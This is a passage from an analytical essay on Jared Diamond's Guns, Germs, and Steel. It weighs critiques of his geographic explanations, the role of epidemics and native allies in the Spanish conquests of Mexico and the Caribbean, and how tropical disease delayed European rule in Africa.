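A larger problem of the same kind is why Europeans, and not the Chinese, built overseas empires. China shared Eurasia's advantages, and Diamond agrees that it was technologically ahead of western Eurasia until about 1400. In the book's final chapter, he explains the difference by the shape of the land rather than by crops. Europe's large peninsulas and high mountain ranges helped keep it divided into rival states, while China's smoother coast and lower internal barriers made it easier to unite. A European explorer whom one ruler turned away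 could try another, as Columbus did, but the admiral Zheng He had no other court to turn to when the Chinese court ended his voyages in 1433.

Blaut disputes both Diamond's geography and his history. Most of the developments Diamond wants to explain took place in northern and western Europe, much of which is a flat plain, and state borders there seldom followed natural barriers. Blaut also rejects the picture of a stagnant, despotic China, and thinks Europe did not overtake it in technology or ordinary living standards until the later eighteenth century. He overgeneralizes when he says European states were usually much more despotic than China. But if he is right about when Europe pulled ahead, Europe's coastline is a poor explanation for it, because the coastline had hardly changed for thousands of years.

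J. R. McNeill goes further, calling it logically impossible to explain a temporary dominance by more or less permanent conditions. India was politically divided for most of its recorded history, and outsiders repeatedly invaded it. The forest zone of West Africa was also divided, but gained no advantage over its neighbours. Europe already had many rulers from the seventh to the ninth century, when it did not yet have its later power.

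"Logically impossible" is too strong, because a permanent condition can have a temporary effect if it matters only in combination with something that changes. Spain's Atlantic coast became far more valuable once ships could cross the ocean and return. McNeill allows for this when he suggests that historians look for clusters of lasting and passing conditions. His examples do show that political division was not enough, and the effects of competition among European states depended on much besides geography.

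Diamond has partly conceded the point. Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes his 2003 afterword, in which he says historians had shown him that Europe's fragmentation, China's unity and their relative strengths were "all more complex" than in his account. This concession need not undermine his main claim, which compares Eurasia with other continents, not Europe with China.

### Whether the account removes blame

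Diamond opens the book with a question from Yali, a politician he met on a beach in New Guinea in July 1972. Yali asked why white people had brought so much cargo (manufactured goods such as steel axes and medicines) to New Guinea, while black people had so little of their own.

The anthropologists Errington and Gewertz think Diamond misunderstood Yali. In Savage Minds' *Diamond's Argument about the Haves and Have-Nots* (2005), a post on an anthropology blog, they argue that Yali was asking about equality and that he resented the condescension with which Europeans denied New Guineans' worth. Yali knew Europeans well. Another of their posts, Savage Minds' *About Yali* (2005), describes his service as a colonial policeman and then in Allied intelligence during the Second World War. A reader of the blog replied that New Guineans would hardly have cared about Europeans' contempt if Europeans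 had not had better technology. Perhaps Yali minded both the contempt and the gap in technology. Diamond's answer could still be correct even if Yali was asking a different question.

Their more serious charge is that Diamond makes colonial inequality look inevitable, which lets rich readers conclude that nobody is to blame for it. The historian Timothy Burke, commenting on the post, objected that they had not really investigated why people liked the book. Farrell (2005), in *Nobbled Savages*, thought the blog's critics of Diamond had misunderstood levels of causation. Explaining how Europeans came to have steel does not explain, much less defend, everything they did with it.

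Errington and Gewertz do identify a gap in Diamond's argument. They accept that guns, germs and steel made certain conquests possible, but deny that having such power is enough to explain how people used it. Pizarro's weapons help explain how he could hold Atahualpa, but not why he took the ransom and then had him killed. Zheng He's fleets had the means to intimidate distant ports, yet the Ming court founded no overseas colonies.

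To explain why powerful societies conquered others, Diamond needs an assumption about motives. Errington and Gewertz say he implicitly treats people everywhere as aggressive and acquisitive. His defenders need only the weaker assumption that, among the many societies with the means to conquer, at least one would eventually try. This is plausible, but it supports only a prediction that somebody would build an empire. It doesn't predict how that empire would treat its subjects, so its officials remain responsible for what they did.

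### Certain, or only more likely?

Saying that geography fixed an outcome is a stronger claim than saying that it changed the odds. The first means that, given the land and its species, events could not have ended otherwise, so a single surprising case refutes it. The second means that the same starting point could have led to several endings, some much likelier than others, so a single surprising case does not refute it.

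Diamond has said things that fit each description. In the 2005 interview with Laichas, he denied that the environment determines what happens and said it "places limits on what's possible". Those limits may be severe, as in the Arctic, where nobody could farm, or fuzzy, as in many other places. This is close to what the French possibilists believed. By 2009 he seemed tired of the argument. Kottke (2009), in *Jared Diamond lunch interview*, quotes him as saying that people can call the Arctic example geographical determinism if they want. But in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* he had claimed certainty, writing that superior weapons would have "assured an ultimate Spanish victory in any case".

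Disclaimers cannot settle whether Diamond is a determinist, since Semple also avoided the word "determinant". J. R. McNeill recounts an analogy of Diamond's that is a better guide. Diamond can predict that between 480 and 520 of the next 1,000 babies born at a Los Angeles hospital will be boys, but he could not have predicted the sex of his own two children. If boys and girls are equally likely, his forecast for the hospital will be correct about four times in five. Similarly, he thinks he can explain differences between continents but not the result of a particular election.

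A hypothetical example shows how an outcome can be very likely for a continent but unlikely for any one state. Suppose each of 100 Eurasian states had a 2 percent chance of founding an overseas empire in a given century. If the states acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With only five such states, it would be about 10 percent. The chance would also fall if one emperor could keep half of the 100 states at home, which is why political division matters so much in Diamond's final chapter.

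Diamond mostly claims that geography changed the odds, but he thinks that between continents the odds were close to certainty. J. R. McNeill therefore considers the book geographical determinism, and "the best entry in that category I have ever seen". Diamond has stronger evidence for ruling out some outcomes, such as an Inca conquest of Spain, than for treating others as guaranteed. A Spanish conquest of Peru also required people who wanted an empire there and a Crown willing to authorise one, and Eurasia's grasses and mammals did not guarantee either.

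## Mexico and the Caribbean: epidemics, forced labour and native allies

Disease seems to depend less on anyone's choices than the other causes in Diamond's explanation. By most estimates the number of Native Americans fell by well over half within 150 years of contact, and epidemics caused many of the deaths. But people also starved, fled, died in mines and had fewer children. Historians disagree about how many would have died if the newcomers had brought their germs but otherwise left people alone.

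### How crowd diseases work

A crowd disease is an infection that can last only in a large population, and measles is the best understood example. People who catch measles are infectious for about a week, then either die or become immune for life. The virus therefore needs a constant supply of people who have never had it. In a population that has long had measles, most of these are young children. An outbreak in a small town soon runs out of people to infect. As *Measles on the Edge* explains, another outbreak can start only after enough children have been born.

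Measles never disappeared between epidemics in cities above a certain size, which the statistician M. S. Bartlett put at 300,000 to 400,000 people, according to the review *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes*. *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles* (Conlan and Grenfell, 2007) used simple models to show that this threshold is lower where the birth rate is high. At 40 births a year for every 1,000 people, a city of 300,000 gains about 230 potential new cases a week, while a village of 1,000 gains fewer than one.

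Measles also spreads extremely easily. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* gives the usual estimate of its R₀, the number of people one case infects where nobody is immune, as 12 to 18. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects only R₀(1 − p) others. The outbreak starts to shrink when that number falls below one, which happens once p passes 1 − 1/R₀, or about 92 to 94 percent. In a population with no immunity, a measles outbreak can therefore keep growing until roughly nine people in ten have caught it. Smallpox is less contagious but follows the same pattern.

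Most people in early modern Europe caught both diseases as children. *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) explains why this helped. Many viral infections are milder in childhood, babies have some of their mothers' antibodies, and parents who are already immune can nurse the sick. In a village that has never had the disease, adults and children fall ill together. Few people are well enough to give care or tend the crops, so some patients die who would otherwise have recovered.

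Europeans without previous exposure suffered in the same way. Iceland had too few people to sustain smallpox, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of the 50,000 inhabitants by Jones's figures. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) lists a lower death rate of 20 to 25 percent for the same epidemic. Even the lower rate is very high, and nobody thinks Icelanders were genetically unusual among Europeans in their resistance to smallpox.

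### Whether the diseases came from livestock

Central Mexico probably had enough people to sustain measles, so population size alone cannot explain why it had no such disease of its own. Diamond attributes the absence to a shortage of livestock. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* traces measles, mumps and tuberculosis to cattle, smallpox to horses, and influenza to birds and pigs.

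Ancient DNA offers a partial test. In *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (Nature, 2025), Sikora, Canteri and colleagues searched for microbial DNA in the teeth and bones of 1,313 people who lived over a span of 37,000 years. They matched DNA fragments to known microbes and kept the matches with the chemical damage typical of old DNA. Pathogens that people catch from animals first appear in the samples about 6,500 years ago. They were most common about 5,000 years ago, when herding was already widespread.

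Herding does seem to have made people sicker, but Diamond's argument depends on diseases that came from livestock and then spread from person to person, as measles does. Leptospirosis, one of the infections in the study, still passes from animals to people. The study could not detect measles, mumps or influenza, because their genes are made of RNA and the researchers sequenced DNA. It was also unlikely to find tuberculosis, which usually leaves little trace in the blood. Some human diseases were older than herding. Sikora and colleagues found hepatitis B in Siberia almost 10,000 years ago, and possible diphtheria in a hunter-gatherer who lived in Russia more than 11,000 years ago.

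The case for livestock as the source is strongest for measles, whose closest known relative was rinderpest, a disease of cattle. The closest known relatives of smallpox infect camels and gerbils, which makes a wild rodent a more likely source than a horse. Jones notes from studies of skeletons that tuberculosis was already in the Americas before Columbus. Evidence from animal remains is still thin. *Probing the zooarchaeological record across time and space for ancient pathogen DNA* examined 346 animal remains and found traces of 29 pathogens, but could confirm only two as ancient by placing them on a family tree. Diamond may well be right that Eurasia's animals gave it more epidemic diseases, but he probably overstates the role of farm animals and understates that of wild ones.

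### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He fought the Tlaxcalans, an independent people whose lands the Aztecs had surrounded, and then allied with them. On 8 November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake, with several thousand Tlaxcalans. The Spaniards took the ruler, Moctezuma, captive. At the end of June 1520 the Aztecs drove them out, killing hundreds of Spaniards and many more of their allies.

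Smallpox had reached the coast that spring with ships from Cuba. It spread to the capital in the autumn and killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for less than three months. The epidemic in the city was over before Cortés began his siege in May 1521. Jones places it during the siege and suggests that the Aztecs might have coped better if it had come soon after Cortés's retreat, but by the usual chronology it did come then. The Aztecs had several months to choose another ruler, Cuauhtémoc, and prepare their defences, and they withstood the siege for almost three months.

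The smallpox epidemic killed people on both sides. One of Tlaxcala's leading lords, Maxixcatzin, died of it, as did other rulers whose support Cortés wanted. It gave the Spaniards an advantage, though not an army, because most of them had already had smallpox and Cortés could influence who succeeded the dead lords.

Cortés relied on native allies to take Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. At the siege he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of native troops. Tlaxcalan porters had carried the timbers of thirteen small warships over the mountains to the lake. Texcoco, one of the three cities that had jointly ruled the Aztec Empire, provided a base on the shore after many of its nobles changed sides. Allied soldiers fought along the causeways and filled the gaps the defenders had cut in them. The besiegers also cut off the city's food and fresh water. Spanish crews captured Cuauhtémoc,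 the Aztec ruler, on 13 August 1521, when much of the city was in ruins.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall argues that the story of a few hundred Spaniards defeating an empire leaves out most of the people who fought. Many early accounts came from conquistadors seeking rewards from the king, and these men had little reason to dwell on what others had done. Restall explains the conquest mainly by disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and thinks expeditions like Cortés's would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing.

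The events of 1520 support his view of the allies. The Spaniards who escaped from Tenochtitlan were wounded and had lost most of their guns. The Tlaxcalans could have killed them, but sheltered them and continued the war because they wanted the Aztecs beaten. Yet the Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without taking their capital, so the Spanish contribution also mattered. Cortés brought ships, horses and steel. He also offered cities that distrusted one another a coalition to join, though few of their leaders can have expected the Spaniards, its smallest member, to end up ruling them all.

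### How many people died

Nobody counted the people of Mexico in 1519, and the first comprehensive census dates from 1568. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah estimated from records of the tribute towns had paid that central Mexico had 25.3 million people when the Spaniards arrived. To turn a quantity of cloth or maize into a number of people, they had to assume how much each household paid, how many people lived in it and who was exempt.

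Other scholars have reached very different totals, as a survey by Koch and colleagues shows. One reanalysis of Cook and Borah's method found that its uncertainties allowed any total from 2.2 to 28 million. Ángel Rosenblat rejected the early tribute records, and he and others who distrusted them estimated 4.5 to 6 million for the whole of Mexico. Henry Dobyns estimated up to 52 million for central Mexico alone.

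Estimates of the population loss depend on the starting figure. Central Mexico had about 2.7 million people in 1568. If it began with 25.3 million, its population had fallen by 89 percent in half a century, but if all of Mexico had only 6 million, central Mexico's fell by at most 55 percent. Dobyns's total is especially weak evidence of how many people died, because he calculated it by assuming that other places had lost people in the same proportion as the Valley of Mexico.

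Koch and colleagues estimated the population of all the Americas by combining 119 published regional estimates in every possible way. The median was 60.5 million people in 1492, with half the results between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They put the population in 1600 at about 6 million and concluded that 90 percent had been lost, with a range of 87 to 92 percent.

That range is much too narrow, because the researchers let the starting population vary but treated the figure for 1600 as exact. They also gave good and bad estimates equal weight, so an error that many historians share would carry through to the result. Even if the population in 1492 was only half their figure, the loss by 1600 would be about 80 percent.

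Regional differences are more useful than the total for working out causes. Jones reports figures that the geographer Linda Newson compiled for several parts of Spanish America:

| Area | People before contact for each one left | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Peru | 58 | 98% |
| Highland Peru | 3.4 | 71% |
| Mexico, hardest-hit areas | 47.8 | 98% |
| Mexico, least affected areas | 6.6 | 85% |
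| Nicaragua | 40 | 98% |
| Honduras | 24 | 96% |
| Chiapas | 5.1 | 80% |

Jones thinks social conditions are the most likely reason for such large differences. They surely explain some of the differences, but in both Peru and Mexico the losses varied with altitude. Hot lowlands have more parasites and intestinal disease, which would have harmed people there under any government. Jones mentions them as a reason why lowland Ecuadorians fared worse than highlanders.

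### Cocoliztli

Two later epidemics may have killed more Mexicans than smallpox did. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives 5 to 8 million deaths for the smallpox epidemic and 7 to 17 million for the outbreaks that began in 1545 and 1576 combined. These numbers depend on a large starting population and would be impossible if Rosenblat's lower estimate were correct. Speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, called the later disease cocoliztli, or "pest", and its symptoms did not clearly match any illness the Spaniards knew.

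Acuna-Soto and colleagues think cocoliztli was a haemorrhagic fever, a viral disease that causes bleeding, native to Mexico and carried by rodents. They also think extreme droughts, which show up in tree rings, made the epidemics worse.

In 2018 Vågene and colleagues identified a different possible cause of the epidemic of 1545 to 1550. According to *The past, present and future of ancient bacterial DNA*, they recovered Salmonella enterica from teeth in a Mexican cemetery that documents link to the epidemic. The strain, Paratyphi C, causes a fever resembling typhoid and spreads through contaminated food and water. *Pan-genome Analysis of Ancient and Modern Salmonella enterica* identified it in a woman buried in Norway about 800 years ago, so it was in Europe long before Columbus.

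The discovery makes a European origin more plausible but does not establish what caused the epidemic. It identifies an infection in some of the people buried in one cemetery, and a search for DNA would miss the viruses that cause haemorrhagic fevers, just as it misses measles. *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into Mexico* still describes the cause as unknown. It also reports that cocoliztli struck Indigenous people hardest, then Africans, and Europeans least. This pattern fits a disease familiar in Europe, but it also fits any disease that is deadliest to hungry and overworked people.

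If the native-fever theory is right, Mexico's worst epidemics were not virgin-soil epidemics. Under either theory, they began 24 years after Tenochtitlan fell, so they could not have helped Cortés conquer it.

### The virgin-soil thesis and its critics

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the virgin-soil thesis its best-known form in 1976, when he called unexposed populations "immunologically almost defenseless". Many later writers, including Diamond, shortened this to the claim that Native Americans had no immunity. Jones objects that "no immunity" combines several explanations that need separate evidence.

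One explanation for the severity of the epidemics is that Native Americans lacked genes that protected Europeans. Jones doubts this, because smallpox and measles probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, which left little time for resistance to evolve. The immunologist Francis Black found that isolated Amazonian peoples responded normally to measles and to several vaccines. He suggested a different genetic weakness: Native Americans have immune genes that are unusually similar to one another's, so a virus that has adapted to one person may be more dangerous to the next. That is possible, but nobody has shown that it mattered in the sixteenth century.

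The lack of childhood exposure has much better support, as Iceland shows, but it explains a first epidemic better than a long decline. Survivors of smallpox are immune, so during a second outbreak a few years later, many adults can nurse the sick and work the fields.

Crosby himself played down genetic weakness and stressed malnutrition, the chaos of colonisation and the lack of childhood exposure to the diseases. So he and Jones disagree less than their reputations suggest. Jones accepts that high mortality was a likely result of contact, but denies that Native Americans' immune systems made it inevitable.

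Koch and colleagues use a simple calculation to support disease as the main cause of the population decline. At least eight major diseases arrived, and a new disease could easily kill 30 percent of an unexposed population. Eight successive losses of that size would leave 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, of the original population. But the calculation leaves out births. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 percent of Europeans in a few years, and Europe's population eventually recovered. Anyone who blames disease alone has to explain why most American populations kept shrinking for a century or more.

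The critics answer that colonisation prevented recovery. *Beyond Germs* (2015), edited by Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund, argues this for North America, where enslavement, war, hunger and displacement killed people directly and made infections deadlier. Forced labour reduces births by separating couples. If an epidemic keeps people from planting, they are weaker when the next one arrives. The slave trade also spread disease. Jones cites research that traces smallpox in Brazil to ships carrying captives from drought-stricken parts of West Africa.

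Some of Jones's comparisons cannot separate these causes from infection. The heavily colonised Maya of Lamanai died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu, but isolation protects people from germs as well as from labour drafts. His military examples are more convincing. Measles killed more than 20 percent of the soldiers who caught it in the American Civil War and 40 percent during the Prussian siege of Paris. Those armies came from populations that had lived with measles for centuries, so bad conditions must explain much of why it killed a larger share than usual.

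### Hispaniola and the Jemez villages

On Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, the native Taíno population fell sharply before the first recorded smallpox epidemic, which suggests that smallpox did not cause the collapse. Columbus landed there in 1492, and a Spanish census in 1508 found only 60,000 Taíno. The epidemic began at the end of 1518.

How steep this fall was again depends on the starting population. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million, while modern estimates range from 60,000 to 8 million. Koch and colleagues call the fall from 4 million to 60,000 an 85 percent reduction, but it would be 98.5 percent. An 85 percent reduction fits a starting population of 400,000, which is close to what most scholars now accept. Unless the very lowest estimates are right, most of the Taíno died before smallpox arrived.

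Meanwhile, the colonists had forced them to mine gold and grow food for the settlements. Men spent months away from their families and fields. Las Casas, who lived on the island, blamed Spanish killing and cruelty. He was campaigning against the colonists, so his numbers deserve suspicion, but Spanish laws also record the system of forced labour.

Forced labour may not have done all the damage on Hispaniola. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak of disease there to 1497, and influenza or dysentery could have killed many people without anyone recording a clear description. The timing rules out smallpox as the cause of the first collapse, but not other infections.

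The Jemez Pueblos of New Mexico provide a better-measured case. Liebmann, Farella and colleagues (2016), in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, studied 18 of their villages. They used airborne lasers to measure the rubble of collapsed buildings, and estimated from it how many people had lived there. Tree rings in the remaining wood helped them work out when each village was last occupied.

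Spaniards first reached the Jemez region around 1540, yet the Jemez population was still about 6,500 in the 1620s. Franciscan friars then built missions among the villages. By the 1690s fewer than 900 people remained, a fall of about 87 percent. Liebmann told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that disease "didn't really start to take effect until after 1620". SMU, the Texas university where one of the researchers worked, lists violence and famine as causes as well as epidemics.

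The Jemez case contradicts the idea that epidemics swept across the whole continent and emptied it before Europeans arrived. Liebmann (2019) says in *A Slow Burning Fuse* that archaeology elsewhere has raised similar doubts. The delay makes sense given how crowd diseases spread. Someone with smallpox dies or recovers within weeks, so a brief expedition across thinly settled country can easily fail to pass it on. A mission with regular traffic from Mexico, however, will sooner or later receive an infected visitor.

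For the same reason, the delay is weaker evidence against Crosby than it first appears. If smallpox came only with the missions, the Jemez were still unexposed when it arrived, and they faced the friars' demands at the same time. Archaeologists cannot separate the effects of the two. The villages also lost people who survived, because the friars moved families into mission towns and others fled during the Pueblo Revolt of 1680 and the Spanish reconquest that followed.

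### Conquest and survival

The Spaniards took control of Hispaniola and New Mexico before most of the recorded deaths. They had defeated the main Taíno chiefdoms by about 1504 and founded their colony in New Mexico in 1598, a generation before the Jemez collapse. So conquest did not require smallpox. In Mexico, smallpox helped by killing a capable ruler and many defenders within a year of the siege, though the siege would hardly have been possible without native allies. It is uncertain whether an epidemic helped Pizarro in the same way.

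Disease probably helped Europeans keep power more than it helped them gain it. As native populations shrank, fewer people could fight and more land was left for settlers to occupy. But population decline did not guarantee European control. The Pueblos had been declining for decades when they revolted in 1680, yet they drove the Spaniards out of New Mexico for twelve years.

Native Americans had no childhood exposure to the newcomers' diseases, so their first epidemics would have been terrible even if every newcomer had tried to care for the sick. Recovery afterwards depended much more on whether people could keep their families, fields and towns together, and on how many of them there had been to begin with. Central Mexico still had about 1.5 million native people at its lowest point, around 1650, and most of them lived in their own communities under native officials. Their numbers then began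 to grow. On Hispaniola, the colonists had divided the last Taíno among Spanish estates, and no Taíno towns remained where a recovery could begin, although many people in the Caribbean today have Taíno ancestors.

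## Tropical Africa: diseases that kept Europeans out

Europeans traded on the coast of tropical Africa for four centuries before they ruled much of the interior. Disease helps explain the delay, because Europeans had not grown up with the local infections. Africans were also less vulnerable to European diseases than Native Americans were, because much of the continent had long been in contact with North Africa and Asia, and smallpox was already familiar there.

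### Why newcomers died

Malaria and yellow fever, both spread by mosquitoes, were the main killers. *The White Man's Grave* (Curtin, 1961) explained why malaria was worse in West Africa than in other tropical places where the British had interests. The local mosquitoes are unusually good at spreading it, and the most common parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*, is much deadlier than the one the British knew in the West Indies. In some areas a person receives a hundred or more infective bites a year, so hardly anyone could spend a year there without catching malaria.

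West African children catch malaria soon after birth. Many die, but the survivors develop a resistance that keeps later attacks mild as long as mosquitoes keep reinfecting them. Europeans arrived without this resistance and went through the dangerous first infections as adults. Yellow fever either kills within about a week or leaves the patient immune for life, and children usually have a mild case. Like measles, it runs out of people to infect, but each new party of Europeans brought more people without immunity, and epidemics broke out among them every five to ten years.

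Curtin thought Africans' resistance came overwhelmingly from childhood infection. Geneticists have since found more inherited protection than he allowed for. For example, a child with one copy of the sickle-cell gene is much less likely to die of falciparum malaria. But most West Africans don't carry that gene, so it cannot be the main reason African adults survived where Europeans died.

The history of Liberia supports Curtin on this point. The American Colonization Society sent Black Americans there, people of African ancestry who had grown up in America. According to *A quantitative analysis of Liberian colonization from 1820 to 1843*, of the 4,571 emigrants who arrived in those years, only 1,819 were still living in the settlements at the end. Some of the others had left, but most had died.

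On slave ships in the late 1700s, crews died at almost three times the rate of captives, even though the captives lived in far worse conditions. *Determinants of Slave and Crew Mortality in the Atlantic Slave Trade* puts annual deaths at 230 per 1,000 among the crews, mainly from fevers, and 83 per 1,000 among the captives, mainly from intestinal disease.

### How many died, and how anyone knows

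Death rates were very high in British attempts to settle in West Africa. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) cites Curtin's figures for deaths among Europeans in the first year: 46 percent in the Province of Freedom, founded in Sierra Leone in 1787; 61 percent on the island of Bulama; and 72 percent among the Sierra Leone Company's settlers in 1792–93.

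Tropical fever did not cause all of these deaths. Most of the people who sailed for the Province of Freedom were poor Black Londoners. The Sierra Leone Company's *Substance of the report* (1794) says that of the 460 who left England, 84 died before landing and nearly 100 more died in the first rainy season. The company blamed the rainy-season deaths on drink and hardship. Curtin found that only 17 percent of the senior staff in the company's own colony died at first, so living conditions probably mattered there too.

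The most widely used death rates come from the British army. *Statistical reports on the sickness, mortality, & invaliding, among the troops* (Tulloch, Marshall and Balfour, 1840) compiled them from army medical records and War Office returns. Each rate is a year's deaths divided by the average number of men present. A garrison of 100 that lost 150 men in a year and replaced each one would have a rate of 1,500 per 1,000. If the risk stayed constant, a rate of 483 per 1,000 would mean that about 38 percent of a group died within a year (1 − e^(−0.483)), not 48 percent.

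West Africa was far more dangerous for British soldiers than other tropical stations. The table combines Curtin's rates with others that Acemoglu and colleagues report, including those for Jamaica and Ceylon in *A Response to Albouy's "A Reexamination Based on Improved Settler Mortality Data"* (2005).

| Troops | Deaths per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|
| European enlisted men, West Africa, 1819–36 | 483 |
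| European officers, West Africa, 1819–36 | 209 |
| British troops, Jamaica | 130 |
| British troops, Bengal and Madras | 70–170 |
| British troops, Ceylon | 70 |
| British troops in Britain | 15 |
| Indian troops, Bengal and Madras | 11–13 |

The figure of 483 probably overstates the risk of death an ordinary settler faced. Feinberg (1974), in *New data on European mortality in West Africa*, notes that many of the soldiers were convicts who had accepted service in Africa instead of another punishment. Many of the deaths in 1825 and 1826 also occurred in the Gambia, and Tulloch thought the rate for Sierra Leone alone would have been no more than 350. The officers' rate is probably too low, because sick officers could go home, and those who died on the way were not counted.

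In Feinberg's data from the Dutch West India Company's forts on the Gold Coast, the death rate was just under 20 percent a year between 1719 and 1760. This can be consistent with Curtin's estimate that 300 to 700 of every 1,000 newcomers died in their first year, because Curtin also estimated that survivors then died at only 80 to 120 per 1,000 a year. For example, if a quarter of a garrison had just arrived and died at 500 per 1,000, while the rest died at 100 per 1,000, the overall rate would be 200 per 1,000, close to Feinberg's figure.

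Better records from the English forts fit this explanation. *Socioeconomic Differences in Mortality among European Settlers in Pre-Colonial Western Africa* (Öberg and Rönnbäck, 2017) traced 3,764 European employees of the Royal African Company through its pay bills from 1683 to 1766. The company paid wages from these lists, so it had good reason to record deaths accurately. New arrivals on the Gold Coast died at a rate of about 340 per 1,000 man-years over their first three years, compared with 225 for the other men there. An earlier article from the same project, *Mortality among European settlers in pre-colonial West Africa*, found that the death rate rose with the share of newcomers, as one would expect if each new party helped start an epidemic.

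### Forts and allies

Before 1850, Europeans in tropical Africa mostly held forts and trading posts on the coast, and they usually needed local consent to stay. The Portuguese negotiated with a local ruler before they built Elmina Castle on the Gold Coast in 1482. Later, European companies paid rent or gave regular gifts to the rulers around their forts. When the kingdom of Dahomey conquered the port of Ouidah in 1727, European merchants kept trading there under its authority.

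African armies also kept Europeans out. In 1824 an Asante army defeated a British force and killed its commander, Governor Charles MacCarthy. Hostility could still deter settlers after a conquest. *The Impact of European Settlement within French West Africa* finds that prosperous districts attracted fewer Europeans where Africans had resisted colonial rule.

Fever nearly drove the British out of Sierra Leone. Three governors died there between 1826 and 1828, and in 1830 the government decided to withdraw as many Europeans as it could and eventually fill every post with men of African descent. It never fully carried out this plan, partly because the navy needed a base for its patrols against the slave trade. Earlier, a British committee had rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts. The government sent them instead to Australia, where no disease protected the inhabitants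 by keeping Europeans from settling.

In Angola the Portuguese did fight their way inland, but most of their soldiers were African. Paulo Dias de Novais landed at Luanda in 1575 with a royal grant to conquer territory, and within a few years he was at war with the kingdom of Ndongo. Local lords who had quarrelled with its king joined him, but many deserted after Ndongo and its neighbour Matamba defeated the Portuguese in 1590. In the 1610s the Portuguese found new allies in the Imbangala, bands of mercenary raiders, who helped them sack Ndongo's capital. Queen Njinga of Ndongo then fought the Portuguese for much of three decades and was still ruling Matamba when she made peace in 1656. After a century of war, Portugal held a few ports and a line of inland forts, but African rulers still controlled most of the interior.

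African soldiers enlarged European armies, as the Tlaxcalans had in Mexico, but they had also survived the local fevers as children. *Disease and Empire by Philip D. Curtin (Book Review)* quotes annual death rates from fevers in Sierra Leone between 1816 and 1837 of 41 percent for British soldiers but only 0.2 percent for local African troops. A European power that could recruit Africans could therefore get around the disease barrier long before it had effective medicine.

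The disease barrier did not protect Africans from the slave trade. European ships took away about 12.5 million people, most of them bought from African rulers and merchants. Curtin suggested that fever even encouraged the trade, because it led Europeans to put their plantations in the Americas and ship enslaved workers there. But in the sixteenth century the Portuguese grew a great deal of sugar on São Tomé, an equatorial island off the African coast that also had severe malaria. São Tomé was uninhabited when they arrived, so African control of the mainland probably hindered plantations there as much as fever did.

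### Quinine and the fall in deaths

Europeans had used the bark of the South American cinchona tree against fevers since the seventeenth century. The bark contains quinine, which works against malaria but not yellow fever. British doctors did not clearly distinguish the two diseases, and many lost faith in the bark when it failed in yellow fever epidemics. By the 1820s they preferred bleeding and mercury. Curtin reports that some doctors took over 100 ounces of blood from a patient. The body holds about 180 ounces, so the treatment must have killed some patients.

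A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost 35 percent of its Europeans. One of its surgeons, T. R. H. Thomson, went on to test larger, regular doses of quinine on himself. He had no fever in Africa, but came down with malaria after he returned to England and stopped taking the drug. In 1854 another expedition, on the steamer *Pleiad*, used quinine. It went further up the river system than any Europeans had before, and nobody died.

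Quinine explains only part of the improvement. In the Royal Navy's African squadron, annual deaths fell from 58 per 1,000 in 1840–42 to 27 in 1846–48, largely before the navy made quinine its usual preventive. Naval doctors had begun to stop treating patients with bleeding and mercury, and captains had learned to anchor at least a mile from shore. *Patrolling the White Man's Grave* also links the fall to limits on contact with the coast.

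Improvement on land is harder to measure. Between 1881 and 1897, officials died at 76 per 1,000 a year on the Gold Coast and 53 in Lagos. These rates were roughly a quarter to a third of the rate for army officers in 1819–36, but officials and officers did different work. Curtin more cautiously estimates that the medical reforms of the 1840s cut European deaths on shore by at least half.

### Why the conquest came after 1880

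Quinine, steamships and repeating rifles, the usual explanations for the late nineteenth-century conquest, all made it cheaper, but quinine and steamships came too early to explain its timing. A private steamer expedition went up the Niger in 1832, though it lost 83 percent of its Europeans, and quinine was in common use on the coast by about 1850. Europeans still ruled only about a tenth of Africa in 1880, but by 1914 they ruled all of it except Ethiopia and Liberia. Curtin calls the medical reforms a "permissive factor", meaning that they allowed the conquest without directly causing it.

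Rifles fit the dates of conquest better. European armies adopted repeating rifles and the Maxim machine gun in the 1880s and 1890s, and at Omdurman in Sudan in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army killed some 10,000 men and lost about 50. But African states could buy modern weapons too, and Ethiopia bought enough to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Its highlands were fairly healthy for Europeans, so it kept its independence without much help from disease. Elsewhere, the weapons gap was partly the result of an 1890 agreement among the European powers to restrict the sale of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa.

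Rivalry within Europe best explains the timing of the scramble for Africa. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, Germany began to claim African colonies in 1884, and governments that had been content with trade now feared that a rival would shut their merchants out. Germany's claims that year included Togo and Cameroon, where malaria was severe, and South West Africa, much of which was too dry for malaria. Better medicine could have made Togo and Cameroon more attractive, but it would have made little difference to the appeal of South West Africa.

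Governments could also conquer a country without controlling its diseases, if they accepted the losses. France's 1895 invasion of Madagascar succeeded even though the army used quinine badly and disease killed thousands of its men, compared with a few dozen at most killed in combat. Elsewhere, the conquering armies were often mostly African, so quinine had to keep only a small number of Europeans alive.

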